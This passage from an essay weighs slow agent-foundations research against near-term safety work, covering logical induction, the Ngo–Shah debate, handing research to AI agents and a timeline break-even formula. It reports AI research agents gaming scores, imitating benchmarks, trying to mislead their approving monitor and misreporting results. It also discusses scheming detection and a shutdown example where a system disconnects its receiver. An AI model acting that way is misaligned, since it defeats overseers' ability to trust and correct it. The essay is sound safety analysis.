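where ℙₙ(φₙ) is the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n*. This holds even if the proofs are so long that the deductive process won't reach the *n*th one until ages later. If the digits of π really are hard to predict, a logical inductor also learns to give about 10% to "the *n*th digit is a 7" for large *n*.

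Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted from such a reasoner, some of them decades old. They designed the algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit, and ten of the other 15 properties followed. No computable method could have all 17. They called the result a partial solution, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, also describes it that way.

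### Why nobody can train a model with it

Logical induction doesn't change what an engineer would do, and Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that they didn't intend it for practical use. The algorithm considers every possible efficient trader and finds its prices by trying one set of beliefs after another, so it is far too slow to use. It also can't focus its computation on a particular question, such as a conjecture someone wants to resolve.

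The guarantees in "Logical Induction" concern the long run, and there is no general way to find out how long that is. Suppose a program could take any provable statement and any level below a dollar, such as 99 cents, and give a day after which the statement's price would stay above that level. Then a person could test any statement by looking for a proof while checking whether its price met these deadlines. A provable statement would eventually get its proof, and an unprovable one would eventually miss a deadline, because its price settles below a dollar. The person could therefore always find out whether a statement is provable. Logicians have shown that no program can decide this in general, so the deadline program can't exist.

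A related problem is that the requirement only limits a trader's winnings over infinitely many days. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices with nonsense for the first million days, it would still be a logical inductor. Any real system runs for a limited time, so testing could not show whether it met the definition, and meeting the definition would not guarantee sensible beliefs while it was in use. Gradient descent needs a measure of error on actual examples, and this definition doesn't supply one.

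Logical induction is about beliefs, and a reasoner can have accurate beliefs and still have bad goals. Its most relevant result for alignment is that a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. That bears on whether an agent can trust a wiser successor, but it covers only the successor's judgement, not its goals.

Garrabrant and colleagues hoped for an ideal that practical methods could approximate. They thought AI scientists would find it easier to build reliable systems if they could relate their shortcuts to a method known to behave well. They compared their work to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which nobody can run either. Its basic recipe of consulting many predictors, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity is now common in statistics. Their hope is reasonable, but statisticians could have arrived at that recipe by trial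 and error.

### Later results

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) proposed a new way to infer the order of variables in time. Judea Pearl's standard approach represents variables as points joined by arrows. Garrabrant instead writes the set of all possible situations as a product of separate factors, just as the 36 results of rolling two dice are a product of six results for each die. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that fixes its value. One variable comes no later than another if its history lies within the other's.

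Suppose *X* and *Y* are correlated yes-or-no quantities, and *Z* records whether they are equal. Suppose also that *X* is independent of *Z*, and that this isn't a numerical coincidence, so *X* and *Z* share no factors. *Y* and *Z* together determine *X*, so the history of *X* must lie within the combined histories of *Y* and *Z*. It shares nothing with the history of *Z*, so it lies within the history of *Y*, and *X* comes no later than *Y*. Pearl's method, applied to *X* and *Y* alone, could not show which came first. The order matters for an agent like Emmy because what she can affect depends on what comes after her choice.

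Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, addresses the fact that the real world is too complicated to be among an agent's hypotheses. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning starts from a list of complete descriptions of the world and rules some out. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a whole set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it might specify only that every second number in a sequence is zero. The agent then picks the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set.

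Theorists have also gone back to AIXI, which Demski and Garrabrant used informally in their 2019 survey as an example of an agent that stands outside its world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to state the failures commonly attributed to AIXI precisely and prove that they happen, concentrating on a version that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Hutter, who invented AIXI, works at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, and Wyeth is at the University of Waterloo, so this line of research no longer depends on MIRI.

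### Reasons to go on

None of these problems is defined in terms of neural networks, so theorems about them would still hold if a new architecture made most work on circuits and steering vectors useless. Some theorists also hope to prove that many different kinds of system develop the same internal structures, which would give interpretability researchers something lasting to look for.

However, independence from architecture also makes this research harder to use in practice. Proof-searching agents and infinite markets are very different from the systems people build, and nobody knows how long it would take to apply results about them to those systems.

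Another reason is that conceptual progress can come suddenly. The commenter on MIRI's January 2024 update who compared alignment to the search for the ether gave Einstein's "miracle year", Newton's "year of wonders" and Darwin's *Origin of Species* as examples. The commenter argued that, from outside, this kind of progress tends to look like one person doing something odd until they explain it in a way that makes sense to everyone else.

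The examples of Einstein, Newton and Darwin are a little less encouraging on inspection. Einstein and Newton had precise measurements and well-tested laws to work from, and alignment theorists have no comparable data about systems smarter than people. Darwin's theory was sudden for his readers, but he had the main idea by the late 1830s and didn't publish it until 1859. His example supports slow research more than hope of a quick solution.

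Logical induction is a better example because it comes from the field itself. For decades, philosophers and mathematicians had listed properties a reasoner ought to have, but had not found one principle behind them. Then five people found a single requirement that implies most of those properties. Someone who measured progress in 2015 by counting solved problems probably would not have predicted this. But this was one success, on a problem that was already well defined, and nobody has yet defined alignment as clearly.

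The same commenter also said that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches. The commenter suspected that MIRI had become too attached to its own framework and had taken the framework's failure as a sign that further efforts were doomed. The commenter wanted a culture that doesn't discourage people from trying.

If few people have worked on aligning superhuman systems, the field's slow progress is weak evidence about how hard the problem is. But many people have worked on what it means to reason and decide well, and they left most of the questions about it open. Garrabrant and colleagues cite research on reasoning with limited computing power from philosophy, economics, logic and computer science, going back to the 1950s and earlier.

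### The exchange between Ngo and Shah

In December 2025, researchers commenting on Google DeepMind's statement argued about whether the field still does enough fundamental work. Richard Ngo criticised choosing projects by their expected impact within ten years. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. He also complained that much of the AI safety field was working on capability evaluations, forecasts, alarming demonstrations and legislation, which weren't meant to solve alignment. He said everyone seemed to have given up, including MIRI's older generation, though they at least knew what they had given up on.

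Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that some people believe incremental work can reduce the risk a great deal. He thought the vast majority of progress in the world happens that way. He named monitoring a model's chain of thought, and AI control, which means limiting the harm a misaligned system could do. He thought either could prevent a catastrophe, although people might not know in advance that they had solved the problem.

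Ngo then admitted that he had run two complaints together, and he sorted research into three kinds:

| Kind of work | Aim | Ngo's view |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Changing what politicians or company leaders do | Not an attempt to solve alignment |
| Engineering-type | Making models better aligned by whatever works | May help, but people would be relying on luck |
| Science-type | Understanding something fundamental about intelligence, so that people know beforehand whether a solution works | Too little of it |

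By this account, Ngo's original list was political work, Shah's examples were engineering, and ambitious interpretability had been science. Pragmatic interpretability was supposed to be engineering but might end up as politics. For example, research on stopping models from acting differently when tested could help fix the models or provide evidence to show politicians.

Shah restated his claim in the new terms and added that "engineering" in Ngo's sense includes much of what most people call science. Ngo accepted this. He also clarified that his claim was that work has to be principled to be reliably good, not that everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence, as Shah had thought. In his view, agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were about the only areas that met this standard, and he couldn't tell whether evaluations, most governance work or RLHF (training models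 on human ratings) did good or harm. Shah edited his first comment to point to the correction, but still held that engineering work, taken together, is clearly worth doing, even though any single project might backfire.

Shah was also surprised that Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50%. He pictured the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, flat where the situation is hopeless or already safe and steep in between. Someone who thinks things could go either way probably places the world on the steep part, where many ordinary improvements should help. Shah allowed for exceptions, such as the view that people can't tell which changes are improvements, but thought few would hold such views. Ngo is unsure whether evaluations do good or harm, which is quite close to that exception, so his position seems more consistent than Shah suggested.

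Ngo and Shah both conceded some points. Ngo regretted calling the work he was criticising "marginalist", and said "given up" should have been "given up on tackling the most fundamental aspects of the problem". He apologised for seeming to count pragmatic interpretability as a central example of work that doesn't try to solve alignment. Shah called his own guess about Ngo's views overconfident and agreed that science-type groups are less likely than others to make things worse. They didn't settle the main question, and Shah ended by saying he was still confused about Ngo's exact position.

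Shah may well be right that most progress comes from engineering, but one more theorist could still do more good than one more engineer. This is plausible because so few people work on agent foundations, provided that a new theorist would have something to contribute. Another participant sensibly suggested that the safety community had probably leaned too far towards principled work in the past and might now be leaning too far the other way.

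Another commenter asked whether curiosity was a safe guide, since it had driven most of the AI progress that people now worry about. The person who replied said that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that deep learning took off when the field put this aside to improve its scores. They admitted that this answer wasn't fully satisfactory, because it is easy to fit history to a theory afterwards. The commenter's objection also applies to agent foundations, since a better theory of how agents reason could help people build more capable agents.

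### More than a decade without a usable technique

The most serious objection to continuing is that, thirteen years after MIRI made agent foundations its main focus, no company uses a technique from the field to make a deployed system safer. The strength of this objection depends on how soon anyone should have expected a usable technique.

Suppose someone in 2013 gave the programme a 50% chance of ever succeeding, and thought success was equally likely in any year between 10 and 40 years away. By 2026 only a tenth of that period has passed without success, so their estimate should fall to about 47%, since 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47. If they had expected success between 5 and 15 years away, four fifths of the period would have passed and their estimate should fall to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the lack of a usable technique counts heavily against a programme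 whose researchers expected quick results and hardly at all against one whose researchers expected to need decades.

But this reasoning could excuse any programme for a very long time, even one that was making no progress, which is why Google DeepMind's team distrusts long bets without milestones. Agent foundations needs some other sign of progress, and the four problems from 2019 give a rough checklist.

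By that standard the record is mixed. The field has done best on how a limited reasoner should form beliefs, where logical induction and infra-Bayesianism are advances. Logical induction might also have helped with the five-and-ten problem in decision theory, which requires sensible beliefs about what would follow from an action the agent won't take. But Garrabrant and colleagues couldn't guarantee that a logical inductor's beliefs about impossible situations would be reasonable, and nobody has found an answer that the field accepts. Progress has been weakest on delegation and subsystems, the problems that bear most directly on whether a powerful AI system would do what people want.

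If agent foundations research were simply failing, it probably would not have produced logical induction or informal arguments worth turning into proofs, as Wyeth and Hutter did. It looks more like slow research that is partway done, though "partway" may be generous. Garrabrant and colleagues also expected that economists and game theorists could already use logical inductors in place of perfectly rational reasoners. That needed no engineering, yet ten years later logical inductors are still not a standard tool in either field. If theorists in neighbouring fields have found little use for the best result in agent foundations, people who build AI systems may have to wait much longer for something they can use.

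## Whether AI systems can finish research that people leave incomplete

Agent foundations research might take people decades to finish. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued that researchers who expect advanced AI within a few years can still sensibly work on theories they have no hope of completing by then, because people could hand the unfinished work to AI systems once those systems can do research themselves.

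Nesov argued that somebody will have to tell the first AI systems that do research what to work on, and that people can direct them towards a line of research only as well as they understand that research. Even a "hopelessly incomplete" agenda can go into a prompt, and without one people would have to rely more completely on the AI system's own judgement about which alignment research matters. A few more years of human work on a theory would therefore let people give better directions later. Nesov thought this applied mainly to agent foundations and decision theory, because interpretability and AI control more plausibly have short-term uses anyway.

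Most defences of slow research depend on AI taking decades to arrive, but the argument that AI systems could finish the research works even if AI arrives soon. David Manheim, who agreed with Nesov, pointed out that an early form of AGI might come soon and superintelligence much later, and that a method that aligns the early systems might fail on the later ones.

One reader suggested a more accurate title would say that, on short timelines, the value of long-term research lies in prompting future AIs. That is a weaker claim than Nesov's title, because research can keep some value and still lose most of it. Another reader made a similar case for research on human ageing, where scientists have to collect measurements over decades and no AI system can speed this up. Theorists don't collect data of that kind, so a capable enough AI system might redo several years of their work in weeks. The earlier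 work would then matter mostly for choosing the direction.

### How much a head start is worth

Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter, accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory would be better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still make such work about ten times less useful. No calculation supports that figure, though a loss of that size would be enough to change what many people should work on. Charbel-Raphaël's main reason was that theory takes time away from monitoring existing models and from governance. Charbel-Raphaël also warned that if current ideas in agent foundations are wrong, giving them to AI researchers could entrench the mistake, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe the argument that AI systems can finish their work.

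Researchers connected with Anthropic have since tested a version of the head start. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, the job of correcting a bad behaviour in a small model. They covered ten behaviours, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents began with a survey of earlier research. Each then proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score on each benchmark was

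(new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

so 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which drops to zero if any one of them fails to improve.

For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the people $150. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts.

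The comparison most useful to the hand-off argument is between two sets of 30 runs. In one set, the agents had to implement a human idea faithfully before they could change or abandon it. In the other, they chose their own direction. Both sets did about equally well.

This counts against Nesov less than it seems to, because both sets of agents had read the same survey of human research. Chen and colleagues write that their comparison tests only whether it helps for a person to set the direction, not whether human ideas help. When they removed the survey from a run on flattery, the improvement fell from 29.4% of what was possible to 20.7%. They treat this result as suggestive because it comes from a single run. An eight-hour idea about a well-studied problem is also a poor substitute for ten years of theory.

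The result is more reassuring about the danger of passing on wrong ideas, because an agent that started with a bad idea got a bad score and could move on. Theorists have no such score, and another experiment showed how agents behave without one.

### Two papers that the original researchers rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central question from each of two unpublished conference papers and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a tabular model differs from what it has processed before. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional money for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

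Reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help, and their opening ideas resembled those the human researchers had started with. The problems came later. The agent working on tables tried six approaches, discarded all of them within 14 hours after small tests, and spent most of the remaining 110 hours writing a paper that argued no such detector could exist. Its reviewer called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

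The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less, but never started over. A rerun of the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, although it found more realistic data.

The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Still, this is the best evidence available on open-ended research, and it suggests that agents have less trouble thinking of an approach than recognising when a failed experiment means they should abandon it.

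If so, the most useful thing theorists could leave behind may be a careful account of what they tried, why it failed and what a good answer would have to look like. The agents in this study had no such account, because the human researchers deliberately gave no hints. The study therefore tested whether AI systems can do research starting with only a question, which is harder than continuing someone else's work.

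In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute propose a direct test, which would take the notes, code and meeting records from a completed project and measure how well AI agents continue the work compared with people. Until someone runs this test on theoretical work, the value of handing unfinished projects to AI systems remains mostly a matter of judgement.

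### Who decides what the AI systems work on

Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that planning for a hand-off changes what researchers should do now. AI systems will pursue a line of research only if the people directing them choose it or let the systems choose. If the leaders of AI companies don't respect an agenda, the work on it will probably be wasted. Jurkovic thought researchers should try to make their agenda credible and agree on how it would help. They should also build the credentials and contacts that would get them hired to supervise AI agents, and put off projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering is cheap. He noted that putting off engineering partly conflicts with making an agenda credible, because engineering results are some of the easiest for outsiders to respect.

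OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports his view that people will do the choosing, at least for now. In September the company announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

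OpenAI made these measurements itself and used an AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) sensibly points out that 3.1 measures how much work the company gives to agents rather than how many researchers they could replace. An intern in this sense could carry out parts of a slow research programme but couldn't take it over.

David Africa, one of the reviewers in the Kirgis study, sketched a similar future a few months before it. In his middle forecast, agents can do tasks lasting about a week by mid-2027. Africa (2026) thought this would let people delegate open-ended experimental work, but not a full research cycle. If progress were much faster, he expected researchers to be managing mostly or entirely AI systems by then.

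AI agents also seem to favour established approaches when nobody gives them a direction. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery came from one family, which built on an influential earlier paper. For power-seeking, 95% used the same type of training. They attribute this to the dominant literature. A second AI system could push agents towards unusual ideas by rejecting anything insufficiently novel, but the results were mixed.

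This supports both Nesov and Jurkovic. AI agents are unlikely to choose an agenda by default if nobody has written it down, so continuing to write about agent foundations has some value. But a few papers by a handful of people would be a very small part of the literature an agent reads, so somebody with a budget would still have to ask for the work.

### Mathematics that a machine can check

The strongest evidence that AI systems could take over theoretical work from people comes from mathematics. On 1 August OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for at least ten years. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the arguments, and people helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean.

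Lean is a programming language for writing statements and their proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step. A writer can mark a gap with the word "sorry", and the checker will accept it with a warning. Quartz (2026) reported that the ten proofs contained no such gaps.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and that most results came from one fixed procedure, which used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. Many, but not all, of the proofs came with Lean versions. OpenAI published the results it judged significant, so the release doesn't show how often the model fails.

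OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts because of problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. Together, these 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the 722, but that is a minimum because experts had hardly started reading. An independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

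Even a correct proof may be hard to use. Melissa Lee wrote in The Conversation that a senior colleague had tried to read one of OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts, on a problem he had long found interesting. He found it so unclear that he would have rejected it at once if a journal had sent it to him. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays her account. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results, and its reply described the result as a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence that the result is wrong. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study also rejected nearly everything, but both papers were bad, so the rejections didn't show whether the reviewers could tell good papers from bad or were just negative.

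It is also unclear how much the model built on unfinished human work. Two mathematicians working on a related problem about the equations of fluid motion accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas for an earlier result. OpenAI denied it. A confirmed case of an AI system completing a half-finished human theory would be much better evidence for Nesov's view than a solution to an already famous problem.

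### Which slow research suits a hand-off

A proof assistant such as Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions capture what people meant. Suppose a researcher wants an AI system that accepts being shut down, and defines this as never resisting a shutdown command. A system that secretly disconnects its receiver, so that no command ever arrives, satisfies this definition. An AI mathematician could prove that the system is safe in this sense, and Lean would accept the proof.

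In agent foundations, finding the right definition is usually the hard part. The inventors of logical induction could prove their theorem once they had thought of judging beliefs by whether a trader could exploit them. A machine could check the proof, but that check would not catch a flaw in the definition, such as allowing nonsensical beliefs for a million days.

Some of this work can still be made checkable. If a person proposes a definition, an AI system could search for something that meets it but plainly isn't what the person had in mind, like the system with the disconnected receiver. People can often recognise a counterexample even when they can't write a better definition. This would help theorists find out faster why their ideas fail, though somebody would still have to propose the ideas and decide when to stop.

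A forum post from May 2026, *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, ranks ten fields by how easily someone can check the results and how much incentive AI companies have to automate the work. Its author, who was just moving into the area, calls the ranking rough and hand-wavy. The top-ranked field is scalable oversight, which develops methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge.

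| Field | Ease of checking (out of 5) | Companies' incentive (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | 3 | 5 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 5 | 4 |
| AI control | 3 | 4 |
| Theoretical alignment | 1 | 2 |
| Agent foundations | 1 | 1 |

The score for agent foundations seems too low for its theorems and about right for its definitions. The score for interpretability is probably too high for ambitious interpretability. The author justifies that score with steering, which is easy to test, and accepts that new methods would probably need human insight.

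Some problems in ambitious interpretability do suit AI agents well. Anyone can check whether an explanation of one of ARC's tiny networks predicts its accuracy, and OpenAI's researchers took about a day on each circuit they analysed by hand. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes that agents form hypotheses about a model's internals and test them by editing the model to see whether a fault disappears. This research plan hasn't produced results, but it gives the agents a measurable target.

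Two commenters on the May post objected to ranking fields, or at least to what the ranking implies. One thought the hardest parts of alignment to automate were also the most important, with complete reverse-engineering as the possible exception. The other expected AI to automate all the fields at about the same time, because current models have enough technical knowledge but lack a general ability to explore. Kirgis and colleagues' results fit this view quite well. If it is right, there is little point in choosing research by how soon AI systems could take it over, and agent foundations would be handed off no later than the other fields.

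If the ranking is right, the hand-off argument is weakest for the research that most depends on it. Agent foundations relies on it heavily, but AI systems are currently good at only half of the job. Ambitious interpretability can use AI help soon, but it has a large company behind it and can probably survive without the argument.

### Who will have the models and the computing power

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought Jurkovic was wrong to focus on the leaders of AI companies. He argued that no company keeps a long lead, so as long as one of them sells access to its best models, outsiders can use them for any research agenda they like. In his view, outsiders should learn to use AI systems well as researchers and needn't worry about convincing executives.

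Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies have far more computing power than anyone else and would use most of it on their own research once AI systems could do that research. Outsiders would also be in a race, since finishing a safety method sooner doesn't help if dangerous systems arrive sooner too. Wentworth answered that several companies have plenty of computing power and only one needs to sell. He also doubted that computing power would hold back alignment research.

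For theory, the 2026 evidence supports Wentworth on this last point. A small research group can afford a mathematical result that takes three hours of computing. Experimental work is more expensive. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. One in ten was using more than $7,000 a day. Few independent researchers could afford either amount.

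Thane Ruthenis raised a different concern, that companies might all stop offering their best models to the public at about the same level of ability. The models might become too useful for cyberattacks, for example, or companies might sell them only to large, vetted customers. He warned that if progress sped up enough, being 90 days behind could be like having GPT-2 instead of GPT-4.

In August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and restricted even its own researchers to running the model in more secure environments. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that the model was released in early September, about five weeks after the ten mathematical results were announced. A delay of that length would do little harm to a slow research programme.

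The model behind the October manuscripts has no release date, and OpenAI has not published its name or the prompts it used. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported complaints about this. A theorist who wanted the best available prover for agent foundations this month would have to ask OpenAI. That makes Jurkovic's advice about credibility and contacts more persuasive than Wentworth allowed.

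Companies can also restrict a released model for the kind of work that alignment researchers do. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research and development. A limit like this would probably affect experimental safety research, which involves training models, more than it affects proofs about agents. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* recommends that companies give safety researchers better access than other users. That would help, though the companies would then decide who counts as a safety researcher.

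### Whether people could trust the results

Several readers of Nesov's post objected that if people need alignment research because they can't trust advanced AI systems, they have little reason to trust the alignment research those systems produce. One commenter, Kajus, called this the big "if" in the argument. Another, Haiku, thought the post mainly made researchers feel better about what they were already doing. In Haiku's view, the AI systems that people would rely on are already misaligned, safety research can't outpace work on capabilities, and governance is the more tractable way out.

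Current agents sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 proposed methods and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI system that approved its plans, with some cases falling into more than one group. None of these became a reported result. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, though some agents working under the main one misreported results five times, which the main agent caught. Neither study is very reassuring about more capable systems, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

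Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if the AI systems are not scheming. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is also systematically wrong. Training an AI system on human approval in such cases teaches it to make the mistakes people don't notice. The system may also make errors unlike those humans make, produce far more research than people can read, and eventually use arguments that nobody can follow.

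They worry particularly about how people would combine many pieces of evidence. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a new model is or isn't scheming. Ten studies then give reassuring results, each of which an honest model would always produce and a scheming one would produce half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten about once in 1,024 attempts, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false a scheming model passes everything. The chance that a scheming model passes is then

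0.9 / 1,024 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

and the probability of scheming is 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9%. These numbers are invented, but the error is easy to make and the ten studies could all be individually correct. AI researchers that share the same training are especially likely to share an assumption.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between checking a piece of research and checking the process that produced it. A hand-off is safest when people can check the research itself. If a theorist has settled on a definition and an AI system supplies a proof in Lean, the theorist can use the proof without trusting the system, but if the system supplies the definition, the theorist has to judge the idea directly or rely on the system's record. One reply to Nesov concluded that the best preparation is a way to verify an approach, along with evidence about whether it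 can work. Pursuing that goal instead of developing the theory as far as possible would probably change what agent foundations researchers do.

People might also run out of time to use whatever AI systems produce. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will speed up most capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research, because capabilities research gives clearer feedback and depends more on engineering. The author spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* concludes that people should prepare now to hand safety work over to AI systems.

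Theory may be a partial exception to that forecast, since feedback on proofs is as clear as any in capabilities research. In 2026 AI systems were producing publishable mathematics while agents still couldn't write an acceptable machine learning paper. The comparison is loose because newer models produced the mathematics. But it gives agent foundations researchers some reason to expect useful help fairly early, if they can state their problems precisely enough.

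## How uncertainty about timelines changes the choice

A researcher can choose between a ten-year theory and a two-year tool without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. Probabilities for different dates and a guess at how much the finished theory would be worth are enough to calculate a threshold for choosing the theory over the tool. Most arguments about timelines are about what else to include in that calculation.

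### A break-even formula

Let *S*(*t*) be the probability that transformative AI has not arrived *t* years from now. Suppose a funder can spend the same budget on either of two projects. The near-term project will be ready in *a* years. It is worth 1 if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then and 0 if it has, so its expected value is *S*(*a*).

The slow project is ready in year *b* and is worth *V* if it is ready before AI arrives. If AI arrives first, people hand the unfinished work to AI systems, which preserves a share *h* of its value. The expected value is

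*V* × [*S*(*b*) + *h*(1 − *S*(*b*))]

so the slow project is the better choice when

*V* > *S*(*a*) / [*S*(*b*) + *h*(1 − *S*(*b*))]

Suppose a near-term project is ready in year 2 and a slow one in year 12, with *S*(2) = 0.9 and *S*(12) = 0.3. If a hand-off preserves none of the slow project's value, that project must be worth more than 3 times as much as the near-term one to be the better choice. The threshold falls to about 2.4 if the hand-off preserves a tenth of the value (*h* = 0.1), and to about 1.4 if it preserves half. After the experiments of 2026, *h* is still very uncertain, though it is probably higher for proofs than for definitions.

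*V* already includes the chance that the slow project fails for reasons unrelated to time. To reach a threshold of 3.0, a theory with a 5% chance of working out would have to be worth 60 near-term projects if it succeeded. People who think near-term methods will fail on superhuman systems may find that requirement modest, while people who expect those methods to be nearly enough will find it absurd.

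When *h* is zero, the threshold is *S*(*a*) / *S*(*b*), which depends only on the chance that AI arrives between the two finishing dates, given that it hasn't arrived before the first. If the annual chance of arrival is constant, a ten-year gap gives a threshold of 1.7 at 5% a year, 2.9 at 10% and 9.3 at 20%. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which asks that its work pay off within about ten years, in effect gives little or no weight to work that pays off later.

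### The price of a pause

Some people who want to concentrate on short timelines argue that the slow work can wait, because only the urgent work will have mattered if AI comes soon, and there will be time for the rest if it doesn't.

The formula gives the expected value lost by pausing a project. Suppose the slow project stops for three years, so that it finishes in year 15 instead of year 12. With no hand-off, it loses a fifth of its expected value, since *S*(15) / *S*(12) = 0.24 / 0.3 = 0.8. If the organisation then needs two more years to rebuild the team, the project finishes in year 17 and the total loss is a third, since *S*(17) = 0.2.

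A hand-off makes the losses from the pause look smaller. They are about 15% and 24% if *h* is 0.1, but only about 5% and 8% if *h* is 0.5. These figures hold only if *h* stays the same, though, and a project paused for three years would have less to hand off.

A pause also lets the team do near-term work and gives the organisation time to learn whether AI is arriving as fast as it expected. With *V* = 3, a three-year pause loses 0.18 of the value of a near-term project, and the pause plus the restart loses 0.3. A good three years of near-term work could be worth more than either loss. So pausing is sometimes right, but the time it takes to restart accounts for a large part of the loss.

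### Diminishing returns and linked projects

The formula compares two whole projects, but a field can divide its effort, and the first few people on a problem usually each achieve more than the hundredth. If each doubling of effort adds the same amount of value and *V* is 2, near-term work has a weight of 0.9 and slow research has a weight of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Slow research loses the direct comparison, but the best division still gives it 0.6 / 1.5, or 40%, of the effort.

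Slow-maturing research agendas differ in how many people already work on them. Arb Research estimates that about three times as many people work on reverse-engineering networks as on pragmatic interpretability, while very few work on the theoretical agendas. Diminishing returns are therefore a better argument for adding another theorist than for adding another person to reverse-engineering.

Projects also affect each other. The basic research behind the Jacobian lens was later used in a near-term tool, and policy work can change *S*. If advocates have a 10% chance of securing a halt that keeps transformative AI from arriving before year 12, *S*(12) rises from 0.3 to 0.37 while *S*(2) hardly changes, and the threshold falls from 3.0 to about 2.5. Advocacy for a halt therefore makes slow research more valuable, and the two compete only for people and money.

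### Whether some timelines deserve extra weight

The formula gives a success the same value whenever AI arrives. But many people in the field think that work aimed at short timelines does more good if those timelines turn out to be right.

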